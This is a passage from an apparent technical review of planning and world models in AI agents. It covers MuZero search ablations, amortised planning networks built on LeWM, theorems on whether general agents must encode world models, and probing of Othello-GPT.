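Hamrick and colleagues did this for all three of MuZero's uses of search. During training, MuZero searches before each move. It then trains its policy to match what the search chose. In the earlier puzzle, the network gave action A a probability of 60% and the search gave it 65%, so training would push the network's figure up towards 65%. Finally, MuZero searches when it is tested. The team compared five variants on eight tasks, with 0% for an untrained network and 100% for full MuZero:

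| Variant | Training targets | Moves in training | Moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of lookahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Full search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

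The gains from the two uses of search in training are close to additive. Using search to produce targets adds 21.8 points to One-Step, and using it to gather data adds 20.0. If these gains simply added, using both would give 88.5%, and the measured result is 90.3%. Medians don't have to add up, but a statistical test on the individual runs also found no interaction between the two uses.

One-Step is a slightly unfair baseline because its model learned to predict only one step ahead, while the models in the other variants learned to predict five. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from training on longer predictions rather than from search.

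Searching in the test adds only the last ten points, but the median hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up and balance a two-link pendulum) | 0% | 28% | 33% |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board | 49% | 35% | 56% |
| Humanoid (stand up) | 77% | 86% | 88% |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 69% | 0% | 88% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46% | 58% | 93% |
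| Cheetah (run) | 89% | 76% | 95% |
| Minipacman (a small maze game) | 68% | 105% | 97% |
| Hero (an Atari game) | 92% | 109% | 100% |

In six tasks, an agent that stopped searching after training kept at least 88% of full MuZero's score, but in Acrobot and Go it kept less. Full MuZero won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, while the agent that didn't search during testing won only 40%. It isn't obvious what Acrobot and Go have in common. Irreversible mistakes don't fully explain the difference, because one bad push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, yet the Sokoban score fell by only 12%.

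The Sokoban results also show that good experience can be useless without good training targets. The agent that used search only to gather data learned nothing in Sokoban, though the same variant beat full MuZero in Hero and Minipacman.

### How much search, and with what guidance?

In most tasks, training with a search tree limited to two steps produced roughly as good a policy as training with an unlimited one. Deeper trees did better in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, and worse in Minipacman, but two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. After the first move in the search, MuZero's balance between promising and untried actions made no difference outside Go, so in the other tasks the agent could have followed its policy from the second move on. The number of simulations mattered in every task, but too many hurt in several, and the agent learned Ms. Pacman well with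 two.

Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents more search at test time than they had used in training. Across seven tasks (all but Go), the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points below the score with the usual budget. Model errors might explain this, so they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. The median was then only about two points above the usual agent's. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also contains information that the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

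A perfect model helped so little partly because the search also relies on learned values. The team tried breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the policy's probabilities, and performance collapsed even with the simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so with five simulations this search tries each action once and picks the one that leads to the highest value. It did much worse than following the policy with no search. The value function had learned from states the policy visits and was unreliable elsewhere. He and colleagues found that the policy keeps the search where MuZero's model is accurate, and the policy seems to keep the search where the values are accurate too.

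Planning should be most useful in situations the agent hasn't seen before. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Search helped more with the simulator, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on mazes like the test ones.

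The search has poor guidance if the policy and values don't carry over to a new maze, and the agent may not need the search if they do. But the rules and objective stayed the same in every test, and most tasks were deterministic and fully visible, so the experiments provide little evidence about how an agent would handle a new kind of goal.

### What a model adds to stored experience

Even the One-Step agent had a model, so a stricter test compares a model with the agent's own records. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, observed that replaying recorded steps resembles planning, because it uses extra computation to improve values without new data. If the learning rule is otherwise model-free, they expected replay to match or beat a model that only simulates steps from states the agent has already visited, because the model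 may simulate outcomes incorrectly.

They tested this on Atari games by having Rainbow, a model-free agent, replay its stored experience more often than usual. With the same small amount of play, Rainbow outperformed SimPLe, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned video model. A comparison between model-based and model-free agents can therefore be misleading if the model-free agent could have made more use of its data.

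The argument doesn't cover every use of a model. An agent can't use replay to find out what an untried action would do, or to look ahead from its present state. Van Hasselt and colleagues also see promise in running a model backwards, to predict which states could have led to the present one. A wrong prediction from a forward model gives a real state a wrong value, but if a backward model predicts an earlier state that never occurs, the wrong value goes to that state and does little damage.

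Learning to predict can help an agent even if it never runs its model forward to plan. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, which learns its codes by predicting rewards and the next code. It then learns action values from these codes, without search or simulated experience. Using the same settings throughout, it was competitive with both specialised and general methods across several standard benchmarks. Dreamer 4's policy also improved when it started from the world model's codes, before it was trained in rollouts.

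### Replacing the search with a network

In 2026, several groups started from LeWM, the small world model that plans by cross-entropy search, and replaced most or all of the search with a trained network. In this approach, called *amortised planning*, the network learns to output directly what a search would have found, so computation done during training is reused for all later decisions. Because the encoder and predictor stay fixed, these experiments isolate the effect of how an agent chooses its actions better than comparisons between whole systems do.

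Nguyen and colleagues went furthest with GC-IDM, a network that receives the code of the current frame, the code of the goal picture and the number of steps left, and outputs one action. Each training example pairs a recorded frame with another up to 50 steps later in the same recording. The later frame serves as the goal, and the network learns to output the action that followed the first frame. GC-IDM never uses LeWM's predictor, either in training or when acting. It imitates the experts and scripted controllers that produced the recordings, not the planner.

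GC-IDM matched or beat the cross-entropy method in seven of eight tests, with 100 to 130 times less planning time per decision. The tests covered four tasks at two sample sizes each, so they amount to four comparisons. GC-IDM led by a wide margin on three tasks and nearly tied on the fourth, Push-T. More search did not close the gaps. Across twelve search settings, with up to 30,000 candidate plans per decision, the cross-entropy method never got above 86% in the two-room task, 76% on Reacher (moving a two-joint arm to a target pose) or 68% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Its best setting beat GC-IDM only on Push-T, by 90% to 84%, and took 35 times as long per attempt.

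The comparison is complicated because GC-IDM receives a new frame after every action, while the cross-entropy planner executes 25 actions between frames. The extra feedback might explain GC-IDM's lead, but replanning more often doesn't necessarily help the planner. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) found that on Push-T, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 90% of attempts when it executed whole plans, but in only 34% when it replanned after every five actions.

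### Why replanning can put off arrival

LePlanner is a network that proposes 25 actions in five blocks, runs them through LeWM's predictor, and corrects the plan using the predicted states and their distances from the goal. It makes three corrections, so it needs 4 × 5 = 20 predictions per plan, compared with 45,000 for the published cross-entropy search. LePlanner amortises the process of improving a plan, but still uses the world model at every decision. It also learns from the model, by backpropagating gradients of the predicted distance through the predictor. Training uses the recorded actions only to discourage plans unlike anything in the data.

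An early version had the same trouble as the cross-entropy method. It succeeded in 88% of Push-T attempts with whole plans and in 52% when it replanned after each block. Giving it 200 actions per attempt instead of 50 made no difference. Bansal and colleagues traced this to the training objective, which counted mainly the distance at the end of the plan. Take two plans for a goal that is one block away, with these predicted distances:

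| Plan | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives and stays | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Arrives late | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Both plans end at 0.014, so an objective that looks only at the end can't tell them apart. If the agent executes one block of the late plan and then replans, it gets another five blocks in which to arrive, and it can put off arrival again. The team fitted a line to the distance D after successive replans:

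D_{n+1} = c D_n + b, which settles at b / (1 − c)

For the early version, c = 0.579 and b = 0.041, so the distance settles at about 0.10 however long the agent continues. The team then changed the objective to count the distance at the block where the goal had appeared in the recording. This change lowered the settling distance to about 0.04 and raised success with frequent replanning to 94%.

The cross-entropy planner also minimises the distance at the end of its plan, so the same flaw may well explain its 34%, although Bansal and colleagues diagnosed it only in their own controller. If it does, part of the apparent advantage over search comes from giving the search an unsuitable objective.

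### Learning to propose a route

Nguyen and colleagues had first tried a simpler network that took two neighbouring frames and output the action between them. It recovered the recorded actions almost perfectly. But to reach a distant goal it also needed the frames in between, which the team filled in by drawing a straight line from the current code to the goal's code. In the two-room task, this line doesn't go through the door. Even after several refinements, the method succeeded in at most 48% of attempts, compared with 87% for the cross-entropy method. The hard part was finding a route, which the cross-entropy method did by searching.

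*LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative network to propose 64 sequences of codes leading from the current code to the goal's code. A second network turns each sequence into actions, LeWM's predictor rolls the actions out, and the agent executes the candidate predicted to end closest to the goal. LeFlow thus learns in advance to propose candidates but still uses the model to choose among them, which takes 64 × 5 = 320 predictions per plan. Whole evaluations ran 4.5 to 14 times faster than with the cross-entropy method.

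The final check with the model is a small search, and how much it helped depended on the task. When LeFlow executed its first proposal without checking it, success over 200 attempts fell from 87.5% to 77.0% on Reacher, but only from 96.5% to 94.0% on Push-T. A variant that output a single predictable route, also without a check, scored 83.0% on Reacher and 95.5% on Push-T. Differences of four or five points are within the noise at this sample size, so the Reacher result mainly shows that a random proposal needs checking, and a good single proposal may need it much less.

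| | Cross-entropy search | GC-IDM | LePlanner | LeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network supplies | Nothing | The next action | Corrections to a plan | Candidate routes |
| Model predictions per plan | 45,000 | 0 | 20 | 320 |
| Two rooms | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T | 83% | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| Reacher | 70% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Cube | 67% | 99% | 82% | 100% |

The success rates come from separate evaluations with different samples, so small differences between columns aren't meaningful. The first two columns come from Nguyen and colleagues, who used 200 attempts per run. LePlanner's figures are for replanning after every block, and its cube score rises to 92% when it executes whole plans instead. Its Push-T figure is the average over eleven samples of 50 attempts, whereas the 98% that Bansal and colleagues emphasize comes from one sample, which they chose after seeing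 the results of all eleven.

### What the tests leave out

GC-IDM and LeFlow did about as well on held-out recordings as on those used in training, so they had not just memorised particular attempts. LePlanner also did well on held-out recordings. But all the goals were later frames from the same kind of recording, and none of the three teams changed the dynamics. Distant goals were the closest they came to testing unfamiliar ones. GC-IDM's success on Push-T fell from 94% for goals five steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away, but its training had included goals at both distances.

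These conditions favour amortisation. If someone moved the door in the two-room task, LeWM's predictor and all three networks would be out of date. Once the predictor had learned the new layout, a search could use it at the next decision. GC-IDM would keep heading for the old door until it learned from new recordings. LeFlow could reject routes that run into the wall, but this would help only if at least one of its 64 routes went through the new door. LePlanner would receive correct predictions, but it learned to make corrections in the old layout, and it is an open question whether they would still work.

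A new kind of request, such as the earlier penalty for moving near a glass, raises the same problem. A search can add the penalty to its objective, but GC-IDM has no input for it. LeFlow could add it when ranking its candidates, while LePlanner would need retraining.

### When is it worth searching before acting?

If the task stays the same, amortisation saves time after enough attempts. GC-IDM takes about 20 minutes to train and saves roughly 10.5 seconds per Push-T attempt, so it makes up its training time after about 115 attempts. The network therefore suits a robot that repeats a task all day. For a handful of attempts in a new environment, search takes less total time, and it needs only recordings varied enough to train the model, not demonstrations of good behaviour.

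Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find that the benefit also depends on how the agent plans. Background planning did better than decision-time planning when both were implemented in their classical versions. In modern versions with neural networks, decision-time planning did as well or better, both during ordinary learning and after a change of task. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' results, in which search helped most when the agent also learned from it.

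Search when acting is therefore most attractive when the goal, the costs or the dynamics change faster than the agent can retrain, and the model is accurate in the new situation. The agent also needs a cost function that doesn't reward delay and a way to steer the search towards sensible actions, since even a perfect simulator was of little use without a good policy and good value estimates. Search can also help in an unchanged task when the policy alone falls well short, as in Go and Acrobot. An agent can combine methods, too. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting GC-IDM propose actions quickly and using the cross-entropy method only occasionally, in tasks where a wrong move is hard to reverse.

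## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

GC-IDM reaches its goals without running a predictor, so an agent can be capable without a separate model, at least on the tasks it trained for. Its policy might still contain the same information as a model. Several theorems address this possibility, and their conclusions depend on what the agent must be able to do.

### The good regulator theorem

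In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and the title became a slogan. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Their regulator responds to the state of the system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest such regulator is deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same state in the same way. They called this mapping from states to responses a model.

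The mapping need not resemble the system at all. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its heater is off. The best regulator always leaves the heater off, and under the theorem this counts as a model of the cellar, although the response is the same in every state. Richens and colleagues make the same objection and don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model.

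John Wentworth repaired the theorem in a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, by changing the problem. His regulator has to summarise its observations in memory before it learns which objective to pursue. For example, it might read a barometer and later be offered a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, it only has to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet can come at any odds, it has to remember the probability itself, because at some odds it should bet on rain if the chance is 70% but not if it is 60%. Wentworth showed that if the possible objectives are varied enough, and the memory holds nothing superfluous, its contents are equivalent to the probability of each state given the observations.

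This is a belief state, so the repaired theorem is about knowledge of the current state, not about what actions do. But the later results use the same idea, that an agent facing many possible objectives has to keep information it would not need for a single objective.

### Coping with a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if its regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to its environment. A causal model records which variables influence which.

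To see why causes matter, suppose that lighting a fire usually produces smoke and an alarm in the same time step. A transition table with the probability of each combination of smoke and alarm is enough to plan for any goal that involves them, but it doesn't show whether smoke sets off the alarm or the alarm produces smoke. If someone takes the battery out of the alarm, an agent that knows that smoke sets off the alarm can predict smoke without an alarm, while one with only the table can't rule out that the smoke will disappear too.

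The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns adapting to new goals in the same environment. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state and receives goals instead of a reward function.

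A basic goal consists of a set of desired states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into a sequence with a fixed order, and a larger goal can be achieved by completing any one of several sequences. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot has to deal with a faulty machine. It can either carry out a series of repair steps, each of which must have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

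The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that may take its whole history into account but must be deterministic. It has a *failure rate* δ (delta) if, for every goal up to depth n:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible robot deals with the machine in 60% of attempts, a robot with δ = 0.2 must do so in at least 48%. Nothing else about the agent matters, including its architecture, its training and whether its preferences are consistent.

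Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from such an agent's policy alone, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent always performs as well as possible, and at most 0.14 if its failure rate is 0.5. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but on goals up to depth 501, the error is still at most 0.10.

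The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01 and n = 51, it is 0.02 even for a perfect agent, so the estimate could be anything from 0 to 0.03. An agent can be fully competent at this depth even if we can't tell from its policy whether a rare event ever happens.

### Extracting a probability from choices

The proof consists of a procedure for finding the probability. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot's gripper picks up a peg, and the true probability is 0.7. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

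- press the left button, then try the gripper ten times and succeed at most k times;
- press the right button, then try it ten times and succeed more than k times.

The first press commits the robot to one alternative. It can take as long as it needs to get back into position between tries, and it will get there eventually because every state is reachable. Its chance of success therefore depends only on the gripper.

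| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Optimal choice | Choices open to an agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right | either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left between k = 6 and k = 7. It would switch there only if the gripper's probability of success were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the observer learns the probability to within about 0.05 without watching the gripper try.

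An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other. It might press the left button as early as k = 6, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. But at k = 5 and k = 8 the difference is too large for it to choose wrongly, so it must switch at 6, 7 or 8. The estimate is less precise but still informative. With more tries, the proportion of successes varies less and the estimate improves.

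A goal with ten tries has depth 21, because it has one sub-goal for the button and two for each try (getting into position to act, and the result). At that depth, the general bound for a perfect agent is 0.14, which is looser than the range in this example. The observer then repeats the procedure for every other transition. The theorem applies to agents that are competent at all goals up to depth n, but its proof uses only a small number of goals like these.

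### Why one step or one reward is not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state even if its policy reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent, which they call *myopic*, only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result. In the two-room world, it would choose A to reach room X whether the probabilities for A and B were 0.8 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. The formal proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and no pattern of choices can rule out any probability. The choice in the gripper query does reveal the size of a probability, because both alternatives depend on that same probability.

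A single goal of eventually reaching some state doesn't help the observer either, because in these environments even an agent that acts at random eventually reaches that state. Octo and GC-IDM work towards one goal image at a time, so the theorem doesn't show that they contain world models.

An agent with a single reward needs even less information. With N states and m actions, there are m^N policies that assign one action to each state. Specifying the optimal one takes at most N log₂ m bits, so an observer can learn at most that much about the environment from it. For 20 states and 5 actions, the limit is about 46 bits. The transition function contains 1,900 independent numbers, 19 for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. Storing each number to the nearest hundredth takes about 7 bits, or 13,300 bits in all. If nothing else restricts these numbers, an observer would need the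 optimal policies for nearly 300 rewards to recover them. This fits the results on value equivalence, in which a model could be wrong in many ways and still serve an agent with one task.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

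| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every amount of experience, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked reasonably well because the agents were competent on average.

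Goals deeper than 50 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the procedure had already recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error that remains.

However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The procedure had access only to their choices, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent that learned without a model would acquire one.

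### Encoding a model without using it

The theorem is about the information in the agent's whole policy, meaning its responses to all the goals it might receive. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. It also doesn't show that the agent stores the transition probabilities anywhere as separate quantities. An observer could extract them from a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history, even though the table makes no predictions.

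Nobody could build such a table for anything larger than a tiny environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network of ordinary size therefore has to generate its responses in a more compact way. It could store a model and plan with it, and it is plausible that training would find something like this. But the theorem doesn't cover this argument, which is about what networks can learn. To find out whether a particular network plans or represents its environment, researchers have to examine its activations and behaviour.

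The observer also can't use the procedure to distinguish knowledge from consistent error. A robot that wrongly believed its gripper worked 30% of the time would switch at k = 3, and the observer would conclude that the probability was about 0.3. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently with its own model, right or wrong, the procedure returns that model with the same error bound. The observer therefore needs independent evidence that the agent is competent before treating the result as a fact about the environment.

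This reliance on competence separates the theorem from older *representation theorems*, such as Leonard Savage's. Those theorems show that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs, which need not be true. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to fit such beliefs and preferences even to a policy that acts at random, which requires no knowledge of the environment.

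Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This follows in one sense, since a sufficiently general agent's policy determines a model however the agent was trained. But model-free training may still be a good way to produce such an agent, and the theorem doesn't show that giving it an explicit model would be easier. The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn how an environment behaves from the available experience, no training method will produce an agent that reliably achieves deep goals there.

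Richens and colleagues also suggest using the procedure for safety. If an agent became better at acting in some environment than people are at understanding it, people could extract a model from the agent and use it to check proposed plans. For the 20-state environment, this would mean querying the agent about 2,000 transitions, which is feasible. A robot with a camera has no such list of states, and they leave scalable methods to future work.

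### Competence in some places only

The bound gives a precise model only if the agent is competent at deep goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent can keep a fixed failure rate at every depth. Suppose an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete some task. If a deeper goal requires completing the task 100 times in a row, returning to the start each time, the agent is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. With 500 repetitions, the figure falls below 1%.

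Lu and colleagues' proof covers deterministic, non-optimal agents that choose actions using only the current state and goal. Richens and colleagues' agents may also use their history, and they need to be competent only up to depth n, so the two results are compatible. But Lu and colleagues' result makes it less plausible that an agent's failure rate could stay at 0.9 as its goals get deeper. Small shortcomings accumulate over a long goal, as model errors do over a long rollout.

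Agents are also better in some parts of an environment than in others. In many tasks, success depends on a few critical steps, such as unlocking a door, and mistakes elsewhere hardly matter. A guarantee that has to hold for all goals is only as good as the agent's worst performance. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. The agent chooses between getting exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in m tries. For a certified transition, with δ below 0.5:

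|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With 25 tries (depth 51), P = 0.5 and no failures, the error is at most 0.02, compared with 0.10 under the earlier bound. This bound is better only for fairly reliable agents at moderate depths, because its second term doesn't shrink with more tries. At a failure rate of 0.1, the earlier bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 500.

Lu and colleagues tested the method in a maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents planned with learned models too, so this experiment also does not show what model-free agents contain.

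A more basic limitation is that the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input. It works out which probabilities are compatible with the agent's choices and certifies the transition if the true one is among them. Lu and colleagues explain that only this filtering step needs the true probability, while the estimate itself comes from the agent's behaviour. But someone who already has the true probability doesn't need an estimate. The method can audit an agent in a setting whose dynamics the auditor knows, such as a simulator, and show where the agent's implied model is accurate, but it can't certify an agent in an environment whose dynamics are unknown.

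### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes removes two of the original assumptions, that the agent is deterministic and that it observes the full state.

A random policy makes the gripper's probability harder to infer because the agent can hedge. If the agent flips a coin between the left and right buttons, it is at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, whatever the gripper's probability, and its choices contain no information about that probability. Cifuentes's result therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and the observer has to look at how likely the agent is to press each button. The table gives all three bounds for P = 0.5 and goals with 25 tries.

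| Failure rate | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes, random policies | Lu and colleagues, certified transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Randomness makes the estimate less accurate, but a competent agent must still encode the dynamics. The last figure in the table is no constraint, since any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5.

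To cover hidden states, Cifuentes gives the agent observations that may be incomplete or misleading, while the goals still refer to the true states. The theorem continues to hold, even in an environment where every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. After it presses a button, the agent can act at random, and it will eventually be in the right position and try the gripper as many times as the goal requires. It can achieve the goal without ever realising that it has. Only its first decision matters, and for that it needs the gripper's probability. The theorem implies that an agent without this probability would fail at some of these goals, not that the agent could learn it from its observations.

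The conclusion depends on whether goals refer to the state of the environment or to the agent's observations. If they refer to observations, an agent in the environment where everything looks the same can be optimal without any information about the dynamics. Cifuentes leaves open what an observer could recover in less extreme cases. Both kinds of goal occur in practice. A warehouse owner wants the parcel to be on the shelf, but a robot trained to match a goal picture only has to make the camera image look right. The result could also fail if time mattered, because acting at random would no longer be a good strategy.

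Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The full gripper query with ten tries lists all 1,024 possible orders of successes and failures. His version has only two alternatives, such as ten successes in a row or s failures in a row. The chance of ten successes is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, which is smaller than the chance of two failures (0.09) but larger than the chance of three (0.027). An optimal agent therefore chooses the failures when s = 2 and the successes when s = 3, which puts the gripper's success probability between 0.698 and 0.755, a narrower range than the original query gives. For deterministic agents with a failure rate between zero and one half, the error also shrinks faster with depth, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

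The simpler goals are much harder to achieve. In the original query, one of the two alternatives always has at least a 50% chance of success, so an observer can check fairly easily whether the agent is competent. With the simpler goals, the best possible agent achieves a run of ten successes about 3% of the time, and a run of 50 about once in 56 million attempts. An agent might well choose correctly between two such unlikely alternatives, but nobody could confirm its failure rate by counting successes.

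### What an agent has to remember

Richens and Everitt's agent is told how its environment has changed, and Richens and colleagues' agent is told its goal. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that has to work out which of several environments it is in. It sees the current state but has to rely on memory for anything earlier.

Suppose two buildings each have a fork in the corridor, and the forks look identical. The agent should take the left door in the first building and the right door in the second. Every good policy reaches the fork at step 5. Taking the wrong door lowers the return from that point by 5 points, which with γ = 0.9 is 5 × 0.9⁵, or about 2.95 points, when discounted to the agent's starting position. If the agent's expected return in each building is within 0.3 points of the best possible, it can take the wrong door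 on at most 0.3 / 2.95, or about 10%, of its visits.

The agent must therefore go left at least 90% of the time in the first building and at most 10% of the time in the second. The fork looks the same in both, so the difference has to come from memory. The general result is a lower bound on how far apart the two distributions of memory contents must be:

difference ≥ 1 − ε / (ρ γ^t₁ g) − ε / (ρ γ^t₂ g)

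- ε is the agent's shortfall from the best possible return.
- ρ is the smallest probability with which a good policy reaches the fork.
- t₁ and t₂ are the times at which it gets there in each building.
- g is the cost of the wrong door.

The *difference* is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example it is at least 0.8. If both buildings were equally likely, an observer who saw only the agent's memory at the fork could identify the building about 90% of the time.

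This holds for any kind of memory, whether or not the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But it covers only differences that affect which action is best. If one door were good enough in both buildings, the agent would not need to tell the buildings apart at the fork, however much they differed elsewhere.

In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues prove that local transition probabilities can be decoded approximately from the agent's memory, but they need a stronger assumption. They add *probe goals* that concern only the next state, and assume that the agent's memory is sufficient to estimate the value of every action for every probe. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because if a probe gives 1 point for arriving in room X, the value of an action is the probability that it leads there. The first theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it implies much less about what the agent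 must store. In the example, one bit for "left" or "right" would be enough, and that bit contains almost no information about how either building works.

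## Do language models contain models of an environment?

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, usually a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The theorems about capable agents don't establish what such a network contains, because they assume an agent that succeeds at its goals, whereas a language model is trained to predict tokens. Researchers therefore examine its activations and behaviour directly. Their results address three separate questions: whether the network represents states, whether it represents transitions, and whether it uses either in its answers.

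### What counts as evidence

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose a network has processed a list of chess moves, and a probe can tell from its activations where the white queen stands. The activations then contain that information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have calculated the queen's square itself, because the moves determine the position and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of chess and apply them to any record of the moves. Researchers therefore use simple probes and train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well on that network, the original network's training has added little to what the probe can read.

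An *intervention* tests whether the information affects the output. Researchers alter the activations until the probe's output places the queen on another square, then check whether the predicted moves fit the altered position. If they do, the network uses this information to predict moves. It may also have other ways to predict the same moves, and it may not use this information in a different task.

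Researchers can also test a network's behaviour without examining its internals. In chess, different orders of the same opening moves can lead to the same position, with the same legal moves. A network that works from the position should accept the same continuations after either order. If it doesn't, it may still represent the position but let other things influence its output. Move order sometimes should influence the output, because it can be a clue to what people will play next.

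### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model received each game as a list of the squares played, without the board or the rules. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

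The top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases for the network trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That network's error rate was still 0.02%.

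The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. A probe with one extra layer misclassified 1.7% in the network trained on random games, compared with 26% in a network with random weights. So most of the probe's success came from what the network had learned.

The team altered the network's activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both missing and illegal moves, the network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when its activations were left unchanged. The result also held for 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors compared with 2.59), which memorised links between particular games and moves could hardly explain.

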